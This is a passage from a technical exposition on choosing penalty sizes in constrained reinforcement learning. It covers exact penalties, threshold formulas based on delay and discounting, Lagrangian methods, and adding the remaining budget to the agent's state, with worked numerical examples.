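A designer would see crashes become a hundred times rarer with each tenfold increase in the penalty, but they would never stop entirely. In a finite problem that meets the four conditions, by contrast, the optimal policy's crash rate drops to exactly zero once the penalty is large enough.

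Suppose instead that the chance of a crash is kv, for some constant k between 0 and 1. The expected reward is v − Mkv = (1 − Mk)v, which is negative at every speed above zero once M exceeds 1/k. With k = 0.01, any penalty above 100 makes the agent stay still.

The crash probability can be arbitrarily small in both versions, so neither has a positive margin. A positive margin is therefore sufficient when rewards are bounded, but not necessary. A finite penalty works if and only if there is an upper limit on how much the agent can gain per expected violation. Jiao and colleagues prove this for optimisation problems in general, where some constant times the violation must always be at least as large as the gain over the best permitted result. In the speed example, the gain per expected crash is 1/v in the first version, which has no upper limit, and 1/k in the second.

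Dividing a continuous range into steps restores the margin in the model. If the agent can choose only multiples of 0.01, its lowest unsafe speed is 0.01, and any penalty above 100 is sufficient. With steps of 0.001, the penalty has to exceed 1,000. A penalty that is sufficient in a simulation with coarse steps can therefore be too small for a real machine, which can move at any speed and would still take a small risk.

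Because of discounting, the margin also vanishes if the agent can postpone an unavoidable violation indefinitely. *Safe Value Functions* rules this out by assuming an upper limit on the time from leaving the viable states to failure. Smooth models of motion often break this assumption, because in them a system just outside the viable states can take arbitrarily long to fail. *Safe Value Functions* argues that real systems often don't behave this way. Its proof covers continuous states but only deterministic transitions, whereas the proof for finite problems also allows random ones.

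### Exact and inexact penalty functions

Optimisation theorists studied the same problem in the 1960s. In *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, Burke (1991) traces the idea of a sufficient penalty to the "big-M" method of linear programming, and its extension to nonlinear problems to Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967. A penalty function is *exact* if some finite weight is sufficient. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) uses the term "least exact penalty parameter" for the threshold above which every weight is sufficient.

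Whether a penalty is exact depends largely on how steeply it rises for very small violations. Suppose an agent has a monthly budget of €100,000 and earns a reward of 1 for every €1,000 it spends. If it overspends by x thousand euros, a linear penalty of Mx makes any overspending unprofitable once M is above 1. With a quadratic penalty of Mx², the net gain from overspending is x − Mx², which is highest at x = 1/(2M). With M = 5, the agent overspends by €100. A larger M reduces the overspending but never eliminates it, because the penalty for a small enough overspend is always less than the reward.

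Burke credits Bertsekas with a general condition for convex problems. The slope of the penalty at zero violation must be at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier of the solution, and strictly larger to ensure that the penalized and constrained problems have the same solutions. The multiplier is the rate at which the best result improves as the limit is loosened. In the budget example, it is 1 per €1,000. The linear penalty has a slope of M at zero violation, while the quadratic penalty has a slope of 0 there for every M.

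The crash penalty is linear in the probability of a crash, but it fails in the first speed example because that probability is quadratic in the speed, which makes the penalty quadratic in the speed too. The designer could instead penalize the speed v directly by Mv, which is exact for any M above 1.

Burke also gives a test that does not depend on the form of the penalty. A problem is *calm* if loosening the constraint slightly improves the best result by at most a fixed multiple of the amount loosened. Burke proves that calmness at a solution is equivalent to the existence of a finite penalty that keeps it optimal among nearby alternatives, and Jiao and colleagues prove a version that covers all alternatives. Suppose driving at speed v causes a crash with probability v², and the designer allows a crash probability of u. The agent can then drive at √u and earn √u. Allowing a risk of 1 in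 10,000 yields a reward of 0.01, or 100 per unit of risk. Allowing 1 in 100 million yields 10,000 per unit, and the ratio keeps growing as u shrinks, so no fixed penalty can offset the gain at every level. If the crash probability is kv instead, the reward per unit of risk is always 1/k.

Many theorems on exact penalties assume that some solution satisfies the constraint with room to spare. Zangwill's result makes this assumption, and so does *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), which presents a method for constrained reinforcement learning. A hard constraint never leaves such room, because it requires the expected number of violations to be zero, and that number cannot be lower. A designer therefore cannot use these theorems to show that a penalty will enforce a hard constraint. The proof for finite problems does not need the assumption, because it relies on the finite number of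 deterministic policies.

Several learning algorithms use exact penalties when they update a policy. One, P3O, penalises the agent only for the amount by which its expected cost exceeds the bound. According to Belouadah and colleagues, its penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if the weight is at least as large as the largest multiplier. Milosevic and colleagues state a similar theorem for their own algorithm. But a weight exactly equal to the multiplier can leave ties. In the speed example with crash probability kv, all speeds are equally good at M = 1/k, so the designer should choose a strictly larger weight.

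Quadratic penalties remain popular because they are smooth. The slope of a linear penalty jumps at the limit, and Burke notes that this can prevent optimisation algorithms from converging quickly. But Belouadah and colleagues explain that smooth penalties typically need a weight that grows to infinity to match the constrained problem. Li and colleagues add a quadratic penalty to a linear one, and their convergence result also lets the quadratic weight go to infinity. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) combines the two types and shifts towards the linear one near the limit, where a linear penalty can bring the policy back within the constraint at a finite weight.

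### When no policy is safe

A delivery robot must cross a town by one of two roads. The main road has a return of 10 and a 0.2% chance of a crash, and the back road has a return of 6 and a 0.1% chance. With a crash penalty above 4,000, the robot takes the back road, but no penalty reduces the chance of a crash below 0.1%.

No policy satisfies a constraint of zero crashes here, so the constrained problem is *infeasible*. A runtime filter would have to block both roads.

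An infinite penalty is no better. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes constraints as infinite penalties and notes that a policy with a finite cost exists only in states from which the agent can stay within the constraints. In all other states, every policy has an infinite expected cost. Both roads would therefore have the same expected cost, and the robot would have no reason to take the safer one.

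A large finite penalty favours the safer road, but it can also make the robot give up a lot of return for a tiny reduction in risk. If the back road were safer by only one in a million, a penalty above 4 million would make the robot give up 40% of its return to take it. When no policy can guarantee safety, *Safe Value Functions* suggests a different kind of limit, such as a bound on the risk.

The designer then has to restate the limit. One option is to restrict the robot's actions with a rule it can always follow, such as a maximum speed near pedestrians. Another is to allow a crash probability of up to 0.15%, a limit that only the back road meets. The designer might also change the environment, for example by closing the back road to other traffic while the robot uses it.

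If the robot may refuse the trip, staying put is a safe policy with a return of 0. Any penalty above 6,000 is then sufficient, but the robot never makes a delivery. The designer should therefore work out the best return a safe policy can achieve before choosing a penalty, and reconsider the limit if that return is too low to be useful.

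## Working out how large the penalty must be

A penalty is large enough when it outweighs everything the agent can gain by breaking the limit. The formula for finite problems, (Rₘₐₓ − Rₛ)/η, gives a large enough penalty, but few designers know the violation margin η. A more practical formula uses the time between the agent's last chance to avoid a violation and the violation. During that time the agent can keep collecting reward, while discounting reduces the penalty's weight.

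### A bound from the delay

Thomas and colleagues derive such a formula for deterministic environments, in which each action has only one possible result. The reward at each step lies between rₘᵢₙ and rₘₐₓ. An action is unsafe if the agent can no longer avoid a violation after taking it, and the violation then follows within H steps, whatever the agent does. From the violation onwards, the agent receives −C at every step forever. Every safe action is then worth more than every unsafe one if

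C > (rₘₐₓ − rₘᵢₙ)/γᴴ − rₘₐₓ

The derivation compares the best case for an unsafe action with the worst case for a safe one:

1. After an unsafe action, the agent gets at most rₘₐₓ for H steps and then −C forever. Its return is at most [rₘₐₓ(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ).
2. After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever. Its return is at least rₘᵢₙ/(1 − γ).
3. Requiring the return in step 1 to be smaller than the return in step 2, and solving for C, gives the formula.

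The count of H starts at the last safe decision. Thomas and colleagues start it one step later, at the first irrecoverable state, so a designer who uses their definition should add 1.

A charge of C at every step forever is worth C/(1 − γ) at the moment of the violation. A designer can therefore subtract M = C/(1 − γ) once and end the run. For rewards between 0 and 1, the thresholds are:

| Discount factor γ | Delay H | Charge per step C | Single penalty M |
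|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 100 | about 37,600 | about 376,000 |

With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the agent can collect at most 9.56 before the violation. Discounting multiplies the penalty by 0.904, so a penalty of 10.6 just cancels that gain. With γ = 0.9 and H = 100, discounting multiplies the penalty by about 0.00003, so it must be far larger. If the agent can still earn reward after the violation, M must also offset that reward, which can total rₘₐₓ/(1 − γ).

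H can sometimes be calculated from physics. Thomas and colleagues note that planning for a car never requires looking further ahead than the time it takes to stop. At 20 metres per second, the car in the earlier example needs 2.5 seconds. If it makes 10 decisions a second, H is about 25, and with γ = 0.99 the single penalty must exceed 28.6. At 100 decisions a second, H is 250 and the threshold rises to 1,134. Raising γ to 0.999 keeps the agent's horizon at the same number of seconds and lowers the threshold to 284, which is still about ten times 28.6 because the agent now collects ten times as many rewards per second.

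### The threshold theorem

*Safe Value Functions* proves a more general result, again for deterministic environments. It measures the agent's horizon by τ, where γ = e^(−1/τ). For γ = 0.99, τ is about 100 steps, and for γ = 0.9 it is about 9.5. The formula has three other inputs:

- T is the longest possible time from leaving the viable states to failure.
- R is the highest reward per unit of time in any nonviable state.
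- V is the lowest return that the best safe policy gets from any viable state.

In continuous time, a penalty is sufficient if

M > (Rτ − V)e^(T/τ) − Rτ

Every larger penalty is sufficient too, and the optimal policy under it is also the best of the safe policies. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take a policy that starts in a viable state and later leaves the viable states. Build a second policy that copies it until just before it leaves and then stays safe.
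2. Both policies collect the same reward up to that point. Afterwards the safe one gets at least V, while the unsafe one gets at most the highest penalised return available from a nonviable state. The unsafe policy is therefore worse if every nonviable state is worth less than V.
3. From a nonviable state, the agent fails within time T. It collects at most Rτ(1 − e^(−T/τ)) before then, and the penalty costs it at least Me^(−T/τ).
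4. A large enough M pushes the difference between these two amounts below V, and solving for M gives the threshold.
5. Safe policies never pay the penalty, so a larger M works too.

If R is rₘₐₓ and the best safe policy earns only rₘᵢₙ at all times, V equals rₘᵢₙτ. Dividing the threshold by τ then gives the formula of Thomas and colleagues, with e^(T/τ) in place of 1/γᴴ. Their bound therefore covers the most pessimistic case. If rewards instead lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can always earn at least 0.5 safely, the threshold is negative whenever T is less than 0.69τ. The agent then needs no penalty, because failing ends the run and makes it lose more future reward than it could gain beforehand.

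The factor e^(T/τ) dominates when failure is slow compared with the agent's horizon. It is 2.7 when T equals τ and about 22,000 when T is ten times τ.

### A robot on a shelf

*Safe Value Functions* illustrates the formula with a robot on a shelf. If the robot drives over the edge, it falls for a time T and breaks when it hits the ground. It receives −1 per unit of time on the shelf, +1 per unit of time falling, and 0 once it reaches the far end. This badly chosen reward makes falling attractive.

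Suppose the robot is at the edge, needs 5 units of time to reach the far end and would fall for 1 unit, and τ = 1. Driving to the far end has a discounted return of −0.993. Falling gives 0.632 before the penalty, which arrives with a weight of 0.368. The robot stays on the shelf if

0.632 − 0.368M < −0.993

which requires M > 4.42. In most problems the general formula gives only an upper bound on the break-even penalty, but here it is exact. Other fall times and horizons give these values:

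| Fall time T | Horizon τ | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4,405 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 295 |
| 10 | 1 | 43,900 |

With a short horizon, the penalty carries almost no weight when the robot is at the edge. A very long horizon raises the break-even penalty slightly, because the robot gives more weight to the negative rewards on its way to the far end. As τ grows without limit, the break-even penalty approaches 6, which is the 5 units lost by driving plus the 1 unit gained by falling.

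### A satellite with three rewards

The choice of reward can matter as much as the delay. *Safe Value Functions* tests this on a simple simulated satellite with a thruster that pushes it inwards or outwards. The satellite fails if its distance from the centre of the planet falls to 1 or reaches 15, where it loses radio contact. Its goal is to hold still at a distance of 10. With γ = 0.6, the thresholds for three rewards are:

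| Reward at each step | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 when the satellite is at rest at distance 10, otherwise 0 | Any above 0 |
| 1 when the distance is between 9 and 11, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 when the speed is 2 or more, minus the square of the thrust | 136 |

The reward for distance alone also goes to a satellite that is passing through the target zone too fast to avoid failure. The reward for low speed instead falls when the satellite manoeuvres to stay safe. Until the penalty reaches 136, some viable states therefore have a lower value than states from which failure is certain.

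Both thresholds are large compared with rewards of about 1 because γ = 0.6 gives the agent a horizon of two steps. A penalty nine steps away is discounted to 1% of its full weight.

### Where to put the penalty

These results suggest penalising the agent at the earliest point where failure is certain. For example, a designer can penalise a car when its stopping distance first exceeds the gap ahead and end the run there, which makes H equal to 1. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, any penalty above 1.11 is then enough, compared with 376,000 if the penalty comes only at a collision 100 steps after the mistake.

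The same applies to spending. Suppose the purchasing agent gains 10 by signing a contract that it cannot cancel and that will certainly put it over budget in 90 days. With γ = 0.95 per day, a penalty applied when it goes over budget must exceed about 1,011 to deter it from signing, while a penalty applied at signing only has to exceed 10.

An early penalty must not fall on safe behaviour. The exact condition, given by Massiani and colleagues, is that from every viable state, the expected total penalty must be zero for every safe policy and positive for every unsafe one. A designer who is unsure of the car's stopping distance might penalise it whenever it comes within 30 metres of an obstacle. This would also penalise some safe policies, and the car might take a slower route than it needs to.

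Designers should also avoid giving positive rewards in states where the agent can no longer avoid failure. The satellite's designer could require a low speed as well as the right distance for a reward. If that is impractical, the designer could end the run as soon as failure is certain, so that the agent earns no further reward.

Large negative rewards in safe states cause trouble because failure becomes a way to escape them. The effect is easy to see when the designer adds the same constant to every reward, with γ = 0.99 and H = 10:

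| Range of rewards | Single penalty needed |
|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 110.6 |
| 0 to 1 | 10.6 |
| 1 to 2 | None |

In a task that never ends, a designer can lower the threshold by adding a constant to the reward at each step, because this does not change the ranking of safe policies. But in a task that ends on success, a positive constant rewards the agent for delaying the end.

Positive rewards in viable states and negative rewards in nonviable ones never raise the threshold. *Safe Value Functions* calls these rewards benign. If the designer uses only benign rewards, any penalty above zero is sufficient, but the resulting policy may be worse at the original task.

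### When outcomes are random

An appendix by Thomas and colleagues extends their bound to random environments, where even careful actions may carry some risk. It counts an action as safe if the agent can keep the total probability of a violation below p afterwards. After any other action, a violation follows within H steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does. The charge per step must then exceed both

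[rₘₐₓ(1 − qγᴴ) − (1 − p)rₘᵢₙ] / (qγᴴ − p)

and

[rₘₐₓ(2 − q − γᴴ) − (1 − p)rₘᵢₙ] / (γᴴ − p)

For rewards between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.99, H = 10, p = 0.01 and q = 0.9, these values are 0.231 and 0.219. The charge must exceed 0.231, which corresponds to a single penalty of 23.1, about twice the deterministic threshold.

The argument works only if qγᴴ is greater than p. Raising the penalty by 1 lowers the value of the risky action by at least qγᴴ/(1 − γ), but it can lower the value of the safe action by up to p/(1 − γ). If p is larger, a higher penalty may lower the safe action's value more than the risky action's.

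The faulty pipe is an example. The safer repair had an expected discounted penalty of 0.9M, compared with only about 0.02M for daily patching, so no penalty for a burst could make the agent attempt the repair. In such cases, the designer has to raise the discount factor or penalize patching directly.

If there is a gap between the risks of safe and unsafe actions, q can exceed p. In the numerical example, no action has a risk between 1% and 90%. Without such a gap, the formula gives no penalty. Thomas and colleagues mistakenly remark that q can never exceed p, which would make their condition impossible to meet.

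A hard constraint in a viable state is simpler, because safe actions then carry no risk. Setting p to zero in the argument gives

C > (rₘₐₓ − rₘᵢₙ)/(qγᴴ) − rₘₐₓ

This is the deterministic formula with γᴴ multiplied by q. For a risk of 1 in 2,000, with γ = 0.99, H = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, the single penalty is about 221,000. Besanson's example needed only 1,999 for the same risk. The bound is higher partly because it covers the case where the risky policy earns the maximum reward at every step of a safe run and the safe policy earns nothing.

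*The Oversight Game*, which assumes a minimum violation probability η for every unsafe policy, gives a similar formula. If asking a human costs the agent c₁ per step and oversight costs c₂, the penalty must exceed

(c₁ + c₂) / [(1 − γ)η]

With both costs at 1, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the formula gives 20,000. It has no factor for delay, so a designer who discounts the penalty should also divide the result by γᴴ.

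For stochastic tasks without discounting, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) calculates the size of the penalty by multiplying the range of rewards by D/K. D is the longest expected time to the end of a run, from any state and under any policy that is certain to finish. K is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. If the range of rewards is 1, D is 50 steps and K is 0.01, the penalty is 5,000. The paper calls this value exact, but it is better to treat it as an upper bound, because a smaller penalty sometimes produced safe policies in the paper's example.

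### Inputs that designers rarely know

A designer can usually get the range of rewards from the reward function. The other inputs depend on how the environment behaves: which states are viable, how long failure can take, how much a safe policy can earn and how likely a violation is. *Safe Value Functions* acknowledges that these inputs are often difficult to obtain.

One answer is to use a bound that needs less information. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy to switch vehicles and aircraft between an experimental controller and a backup. For a deterministic system with n states and no negative rewards, they prove that a penalty of

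rₘₐₓ / [γⁿ(1 − γ)]

is sufficient. As in the bound on the violation margin, n steps are enough to reach any failure. The bound also gives a test: a safe policy exists if and only if the best penalised return is zero or more.

A designer who knows so little must set a huge penalty. The satellite simulation used a grid of 401 by 301 states. With γ = 0.6, the formula gives a penalty with more than 26,000 digits, although 111 was enough for the reward that depended on distance. If the transitions are random, the designer must also divide this penalty by the probability of the least likely path of n steps.

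In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced n with the maximum length of a run, which was 150 or 400 steps. With γ = 0.995 and a maximum reward of 1, this gives penalties of about 424 and 1,485, which ordinary software can handle. The substitution is reasonable if only violations within a run matter.

In *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, Ni, Li and colleagues (2025) set the collision penalty for agents that must reach a target within a time limit without colliding. They first train the agents without the collision constraint to find the shortest time needed to reach the target. For the full problem, if the target is worth α and the agents should reach it as fast as possible, the penalty must exceed α/γᵏ, where k is the time limit minus that shortest time.

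Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. The agent records the highest and lowest returns it has predicted for any state, and whenever it enters an unsafe state it receives a penalty equal to the difference between them. This estimate treats K as 1, its value in a deterministic environment. In a stochastic environment, the penalty grows as accidents lower the predicted returns. The agent therefore has to fail repeatedly to learn how large the penalty must be, which is acceptable in a simulator but rarely on a real machine.

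### How well calculated penalties work

Thomas and colleagues tested their formula on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. Each robot earned reward for moving forward. A run ended when the robot committed a violation, which meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. The standard versions of three of these tasks add a bonus to the reward for each step the robot stays upright. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus because it already discourages failure, as do the constants added to rewards above.

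Their algorithm learns a model of the robot's movements from experience and uses it to predict the next 10 steps. It takes rₘᵢₙ and rₘₐₓ from the rewards seen so far and recalculates C as training proceeds. H is still a guess, and they chose 10 over 5 because it worked slightly better when they tried both.

They compared the algorithm with four methods that learn without a model and treat safety separately from reward. Three of these, including a Lagrangian method, adjust or penalise the policy according to its estimated risk, and the fourth hands control to a recovery policy when it predicts danger. On average over five runs per task, the new algorithm earned similar or higher returns with far fewer violations.

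Part of that advantage probably came from the learned model rather than the penalty. A fairer comparison is with the same model-based algorithm at C = 0, which learned about as quickly but committed more violations. Even with the penalty, the robots fell during training. Thomas and colleagues prove that actions are safe when the agent assumes the worst outcome its model allows and some action still looks good enough. In the experiments, they averaged over the model's predictions instead, because assuming the worst made the agent explore too little. The proof therefore does not cover the algorithm they tested.

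Larger penalties remain sufficient in theory, but experiments show that very large ones can slow learning. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C at higher values, violations fell but the robots learned their tasks more slowly. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found the same trade-off in a small grid with a lava pit, where small penalties left the agent unsafe and large ones lengthened training. Massiani and colleagues warn that very high penalties can also make training numerically unstable when a neural network estimates the returns.

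Ni and colleagues tested penalties above and below a calculated threshold. Three simulated agents had to cover three landmarks as quickly as possible without colliding, for a reward of 10. A collision penalty of 12.5, just above the threshold, gave the best overall results. The agents collided more often when the penalty was 1.25, while at 125 they avoided collisions but took longer and more often failed to cover the landmarks. The pattern was similar when the agents had to minimise their movements, with penalties of 1.05, 10.5 and 105. Each comparison used only three training runs, but the results support setting the penalty slightly above the threshold when the designer can calculate that threshold.

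## Dealing with limits on risk, averages and budgets

A fixed penalty works less well when the designer allows some violations than when the limit is zero. The agent should use its allowance and then commit no more violations, but a fixed penalty usually makes it either exceed the limit or leave the allowance unused. Methods for nonzero limits therefore adjust the penalty during training or add a record of past violations to the agent's state.

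### An allowed risk of 0.01

In an example from *Safe Value Functions*, an agent chooses once between two actions. The safe action earns nothing, while the risky action earns 1 and then leads to certain failure. The reward comes one step after the start, so with a discount factor of 0.1 it is worth 0.1. The designer allows a discounted risk of 0.01.

If the agent takes the risky action with probability θ, its expected return and discounted risk are both 0.1θ. The best policy within the limit therefore has θ = 0.1. It fails in 10% of runs, but its discounted risk is 0.01.

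Suppose the designer drops the limit and subtracts a penalty p for failure instead. The penalty arrives one step after the reward, so its weight is 0.01. The penalised return is

0.1θ − 0.01pθ = 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p)

| Penalty p | Optimal θ | Discounted risk | Return before the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Exactly 10 | Any value from 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Above 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
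| Best policy within the limit | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

As with the unapproved order, the agent either always takes the risk or never does, except at the tie, where a training algorithm can return any mixture of the two actions. If the designer raises the allowed risk to 0.05, the right value of θ rises to 0.5, but the tie stays at 10 because the allowed risk doesn't affect which policies the penalty makes optimal.

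A penalty above 10 keeps the agent within the limit, but the agent gives up some of the return it could have earned. This loss is often smaller when the agent has more options. For example, a third action might earn 0.2 and fail 8% of the time, for a return of 0.02 and a discounted risk of 0.008. Any penalty between about 8.7 and 25 would then make this action optimal. The best mixture of actions within the limit returns about 0.0217, so a fixed penalty in that range achieves 92% of the best possible return.

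A risk limit of zero is a special case because the designer can enforce it by forbidding every action that might lead out of the viable states. The remaining problem is an ordinary one with a deterministic optimal policy, and a penalty above the threshold calculated earlier leads to the same policy. A limit above zero cannot be turned into a list of forbidden actions, because whether the agent may take a risk in one state depends on how often it takes risks in others.

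### Lagrange multipliers and strong duality

The standard method for an average limit is to search for the right penalty. Let R(π) be the expected return of a policy π, C(π) its expected cost and d the limit on that cost. The *Lagrangian* is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty for each unit of cost above the limit, and a bonus for each unit below it. The method rests on four facts:

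1. A policy that meets the limit has C(π) ≤ d, so its Lagrangian is at least as high as its return.
2. For any λ of zero or more, the highest Lagrangian of any policy is therefore an upper bound on the best return within the limit.
3. Different multipliers give different upper bounds. The *dual problem* is to find the multiplier λ* that gives the lowest one. This is a convex problem, so it has no false minima in which a search could get stuck.
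4. In constrained Markov decision processes, the lowest upper bound equals the best return within the limit. This is *strong duality*.

In the example, R and C are both 0.1θ and d is 0.01:

| Multiplier λ | Policy with the highest Lagrangian | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always take the risk | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | Always take the risk | 0.055 |
| 1 | Any policy | 0.01 |
| 2 | Never take the risk | 0.02 |

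The lowest bound is 0.01, which equals the return of the best policy within the limit. The multiplier is 1, while the penalty was 10, because the multiplier applies directly to the discounted risk. The penalty came one step later, so discounting reduced it by nine tenths.

Strong duality means that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value. It does not guarantee that a policy maximising return under the best penalty will meet the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that every optimal policy of the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but other policies may maximise it too. If only one policy maximises it, that policy solves the constrained problem. In the example, every policy maximises it, including the one that always fails.

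Training algorithms usually find λ* by trial and error. They run the current policy for a while, measure its cost and update the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α × (measured cost − d))

Here α is a small step size. The multiplier rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it has room to spare.

In the example, the agent always takes the risk while λ is below 1, and each such period raises λ by 0.09α. It never takes the risk while λ is above 1, and each of those periods lowers λ by 0.01α. The multiplier therefore settles into a cycle with about nine safe periods for every risky one. On average the agent takes the risk 10% of the time, as it should. But an engineer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets an agent that either always takes the risk or never does.

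With a single limit d, the engineer can fix this by keeping one policy from each side of the switch. Suppose both maximise the Lagrangian at λ*, and the first has a cost C₁ above d while the second has a cost C₂ below it. The agent should then follow the first policy in a fraction (d − C₂)/(C₁ − C₂) of runs, which here is (0.01 − 0)/(0.1 − 0), or 10%.

### A task that no weighted sum of rewards can specify

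Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that the difficulty also arises in an ordinary monitoring task. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base.

One solution is to choose between the two available moves at random, with equal probability, at every step. The agent then spends a third of its time in each place. Now suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for each step at the base and rewards of λ₁ and λ₂ for each step at the two sites:

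- If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can and spends half its time there. That leaves too little for the sites.
- If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the agent stays at the first site forever, and the same happens at the second site if λ₂ is the larger.
- If both are exactly 1, every step earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal.

No choice of weights makes the agent prefer the right policies to the wrong ones.

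As a remedy, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose adding the multipliers to the agent's state and continuing to update them after training. During training, the agent practises with many values of the multipliers and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to learn, for each value, the policy that maximises the weighted reward. Once deployed, the agent starts with the multipliers at zero. While it neglects a site, that site's multiplier rises. When the multiplier exceeds 1, the agent goes to the site and stays until the multiplier has fallen again.

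Each multiplier acts as a memory of how far the agent has fallen behind its target for one site. With the paper's settings, it reaches 1 when the agent is 20 steps short. Memory can replace randomisation here, because an agent that repeats the cycle base, first site, first site, base, second site, second site also spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that an agent run in this way meets every average limit in the long run with probability 1. Its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. They also tested a harder version with four regions where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. All 100 test runs, each of 200,000 steps, met all four requirements.

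Ordinary Lagrangian training also reaches the right averages if it never stops, but it reacts more slowly. In the test with two sites, the policy switched about 8,000 rounds after the multiplier passed 1, because the agent had to relearn what to do. An agent with the multipliers in its state has already learned both behaviours and can switch at once.

The guarantee assumes that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, so it does not apply to hard constraints. It also covers only long-run averages, so the agent can neglect a site for a whole day and make up for it later.

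### Average limits and limits on every run

A purchasing agent has a budget of €100,000 for the month. Early in the month, an unavoidable repair costs either nothing or €100,000, with equal probability. Later the agent can earn a reward of 100 by ordering equipment for €100,000.

| Policy | Expected reward | Mean spending | Months over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order half the time, at random | 50 | €100,000 | 25% |
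| Order only if there was no repair | 50 | €100,000 | 0% |
| Never order | 0 | €50,000 | 0% |

This example is adapted from *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024). The two policies that order equipment have the same average spending and expected reward, so a limit on average spending gives the agent no reason to prefer either. But the random policy spends double the budget in a quarter of months. A smaller average budget would not help much. To stop a policy that ignores past costs from ever overspending, the company would have to lower the average budget to €50,000, and the agent would then never order anything.

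Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured the same effect in a simulated car that has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The budget was 25 units of cost per run. They trained one agent to keep its average cost within the budget and another to keep its expected overspending close to zero:

| Limit used in training | Mean return | Mean cost | Runs over budget | Mean cost of those runs |
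|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36% | 46.0 |
| Expected overspending | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% | 31.4 |

The agent with the average limit met that limit, but more than a third of its runs went over budget. Limiting overspending cut the number of over-budget runs by about three quarters and reduced return by 2%.

This can happen even without randomness in the environment. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a deterministic double pendulum. Under an average limit, the agents focused on the task from some starting positions and on safety from others. The average met the limit, but the cost of individual runs varied widely.

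### Adding the remaining budget to the state

An agent that can see how much money it has left can follow the second policy in the purchasing example. It starts with €100,000, has either €100,000 or nothing left after the repair, and orders only in the first case. Sootla and colleagues build a general method on this idea. They add the remaining budget z to the state and update it after each step:

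z ← (z − cost)/γ_c

Here γ_c is the discount factor for costs. With γ_c = 1, the value they used for their own method in the experiments, z is the remaining budget. They also change the reward so that the agent gets its usual reward while z is zero or more, and −n at every step once z is negative.

If n were infinite, an optimal policy with a finite expected loss would stay within the budget in every run. Software must use a finite n, and Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable values approach those of the infinite case as n grows. They do not prove that a finite n can be large enough to keep every run within the budget. But once the state includes the remaining budget z, keeping z at or above zero is an ordinary hard constraint, so the earlier conditions for a sufficient penalty apply.

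On a pendulum swing-up task, three algorithms with this change stayed within budget in every test run, while Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms sometimes exceeded it. Each algorithm had 500 test runs, too few to rule out rare violations. On a harder navigation task, a few runs exceeded the budget.

In the experiments, the double-pendulum agent became too cautious when the state didn't include the remaining budget. It left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task. The size of n mattered less, but raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, while values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems, since ordinary costs in this task lay between 0 and 1.

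The method also lets one agent learn to handle many budgets. Sootla and colleagues drew a random budget between 5 and 100 at the start of each training run, and the resulting policies stayed within budgets of 40, 60 and 80 without retraining. But the agent can still exceed its budget during training, because it learns from the penalties it receives.

### How large the penalty on overspending must be

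Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, also add accumulated cost to the state, but they make the penalty proportional to the cost. A run is penalized only if it exceeds the budget B, in which case it loses λ times its total cost. They divide any penalty applied at step t by γᵗ, so that exceeding the budget late counts as much as exceeding it early.

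They calculate how large λ must be to keep the probability of overspending below a chosen level η. Let R* be the highest expected return without any limit, and R_B the highest expected return of a policy that never exceeds the budget. The penalty is large enough if

λ ≥ (R* − R_B)/(ηB)

The proof is short:

1. A policy that never exceeds the budget pays no penalty, so the optimal penalised return is at least R_B.
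2. No policy earns more than R* before the penalty, so the optimal policy's expected penalty is at most R* − R_B.
3. Every run over budget costs more than B, so its penalty is more than λB. The expected penalty is therefore at least λB times the probability of overspending.
4. That probability is then at most (R* − R_B)/(λB), and choosing λ as above brings it down to η.

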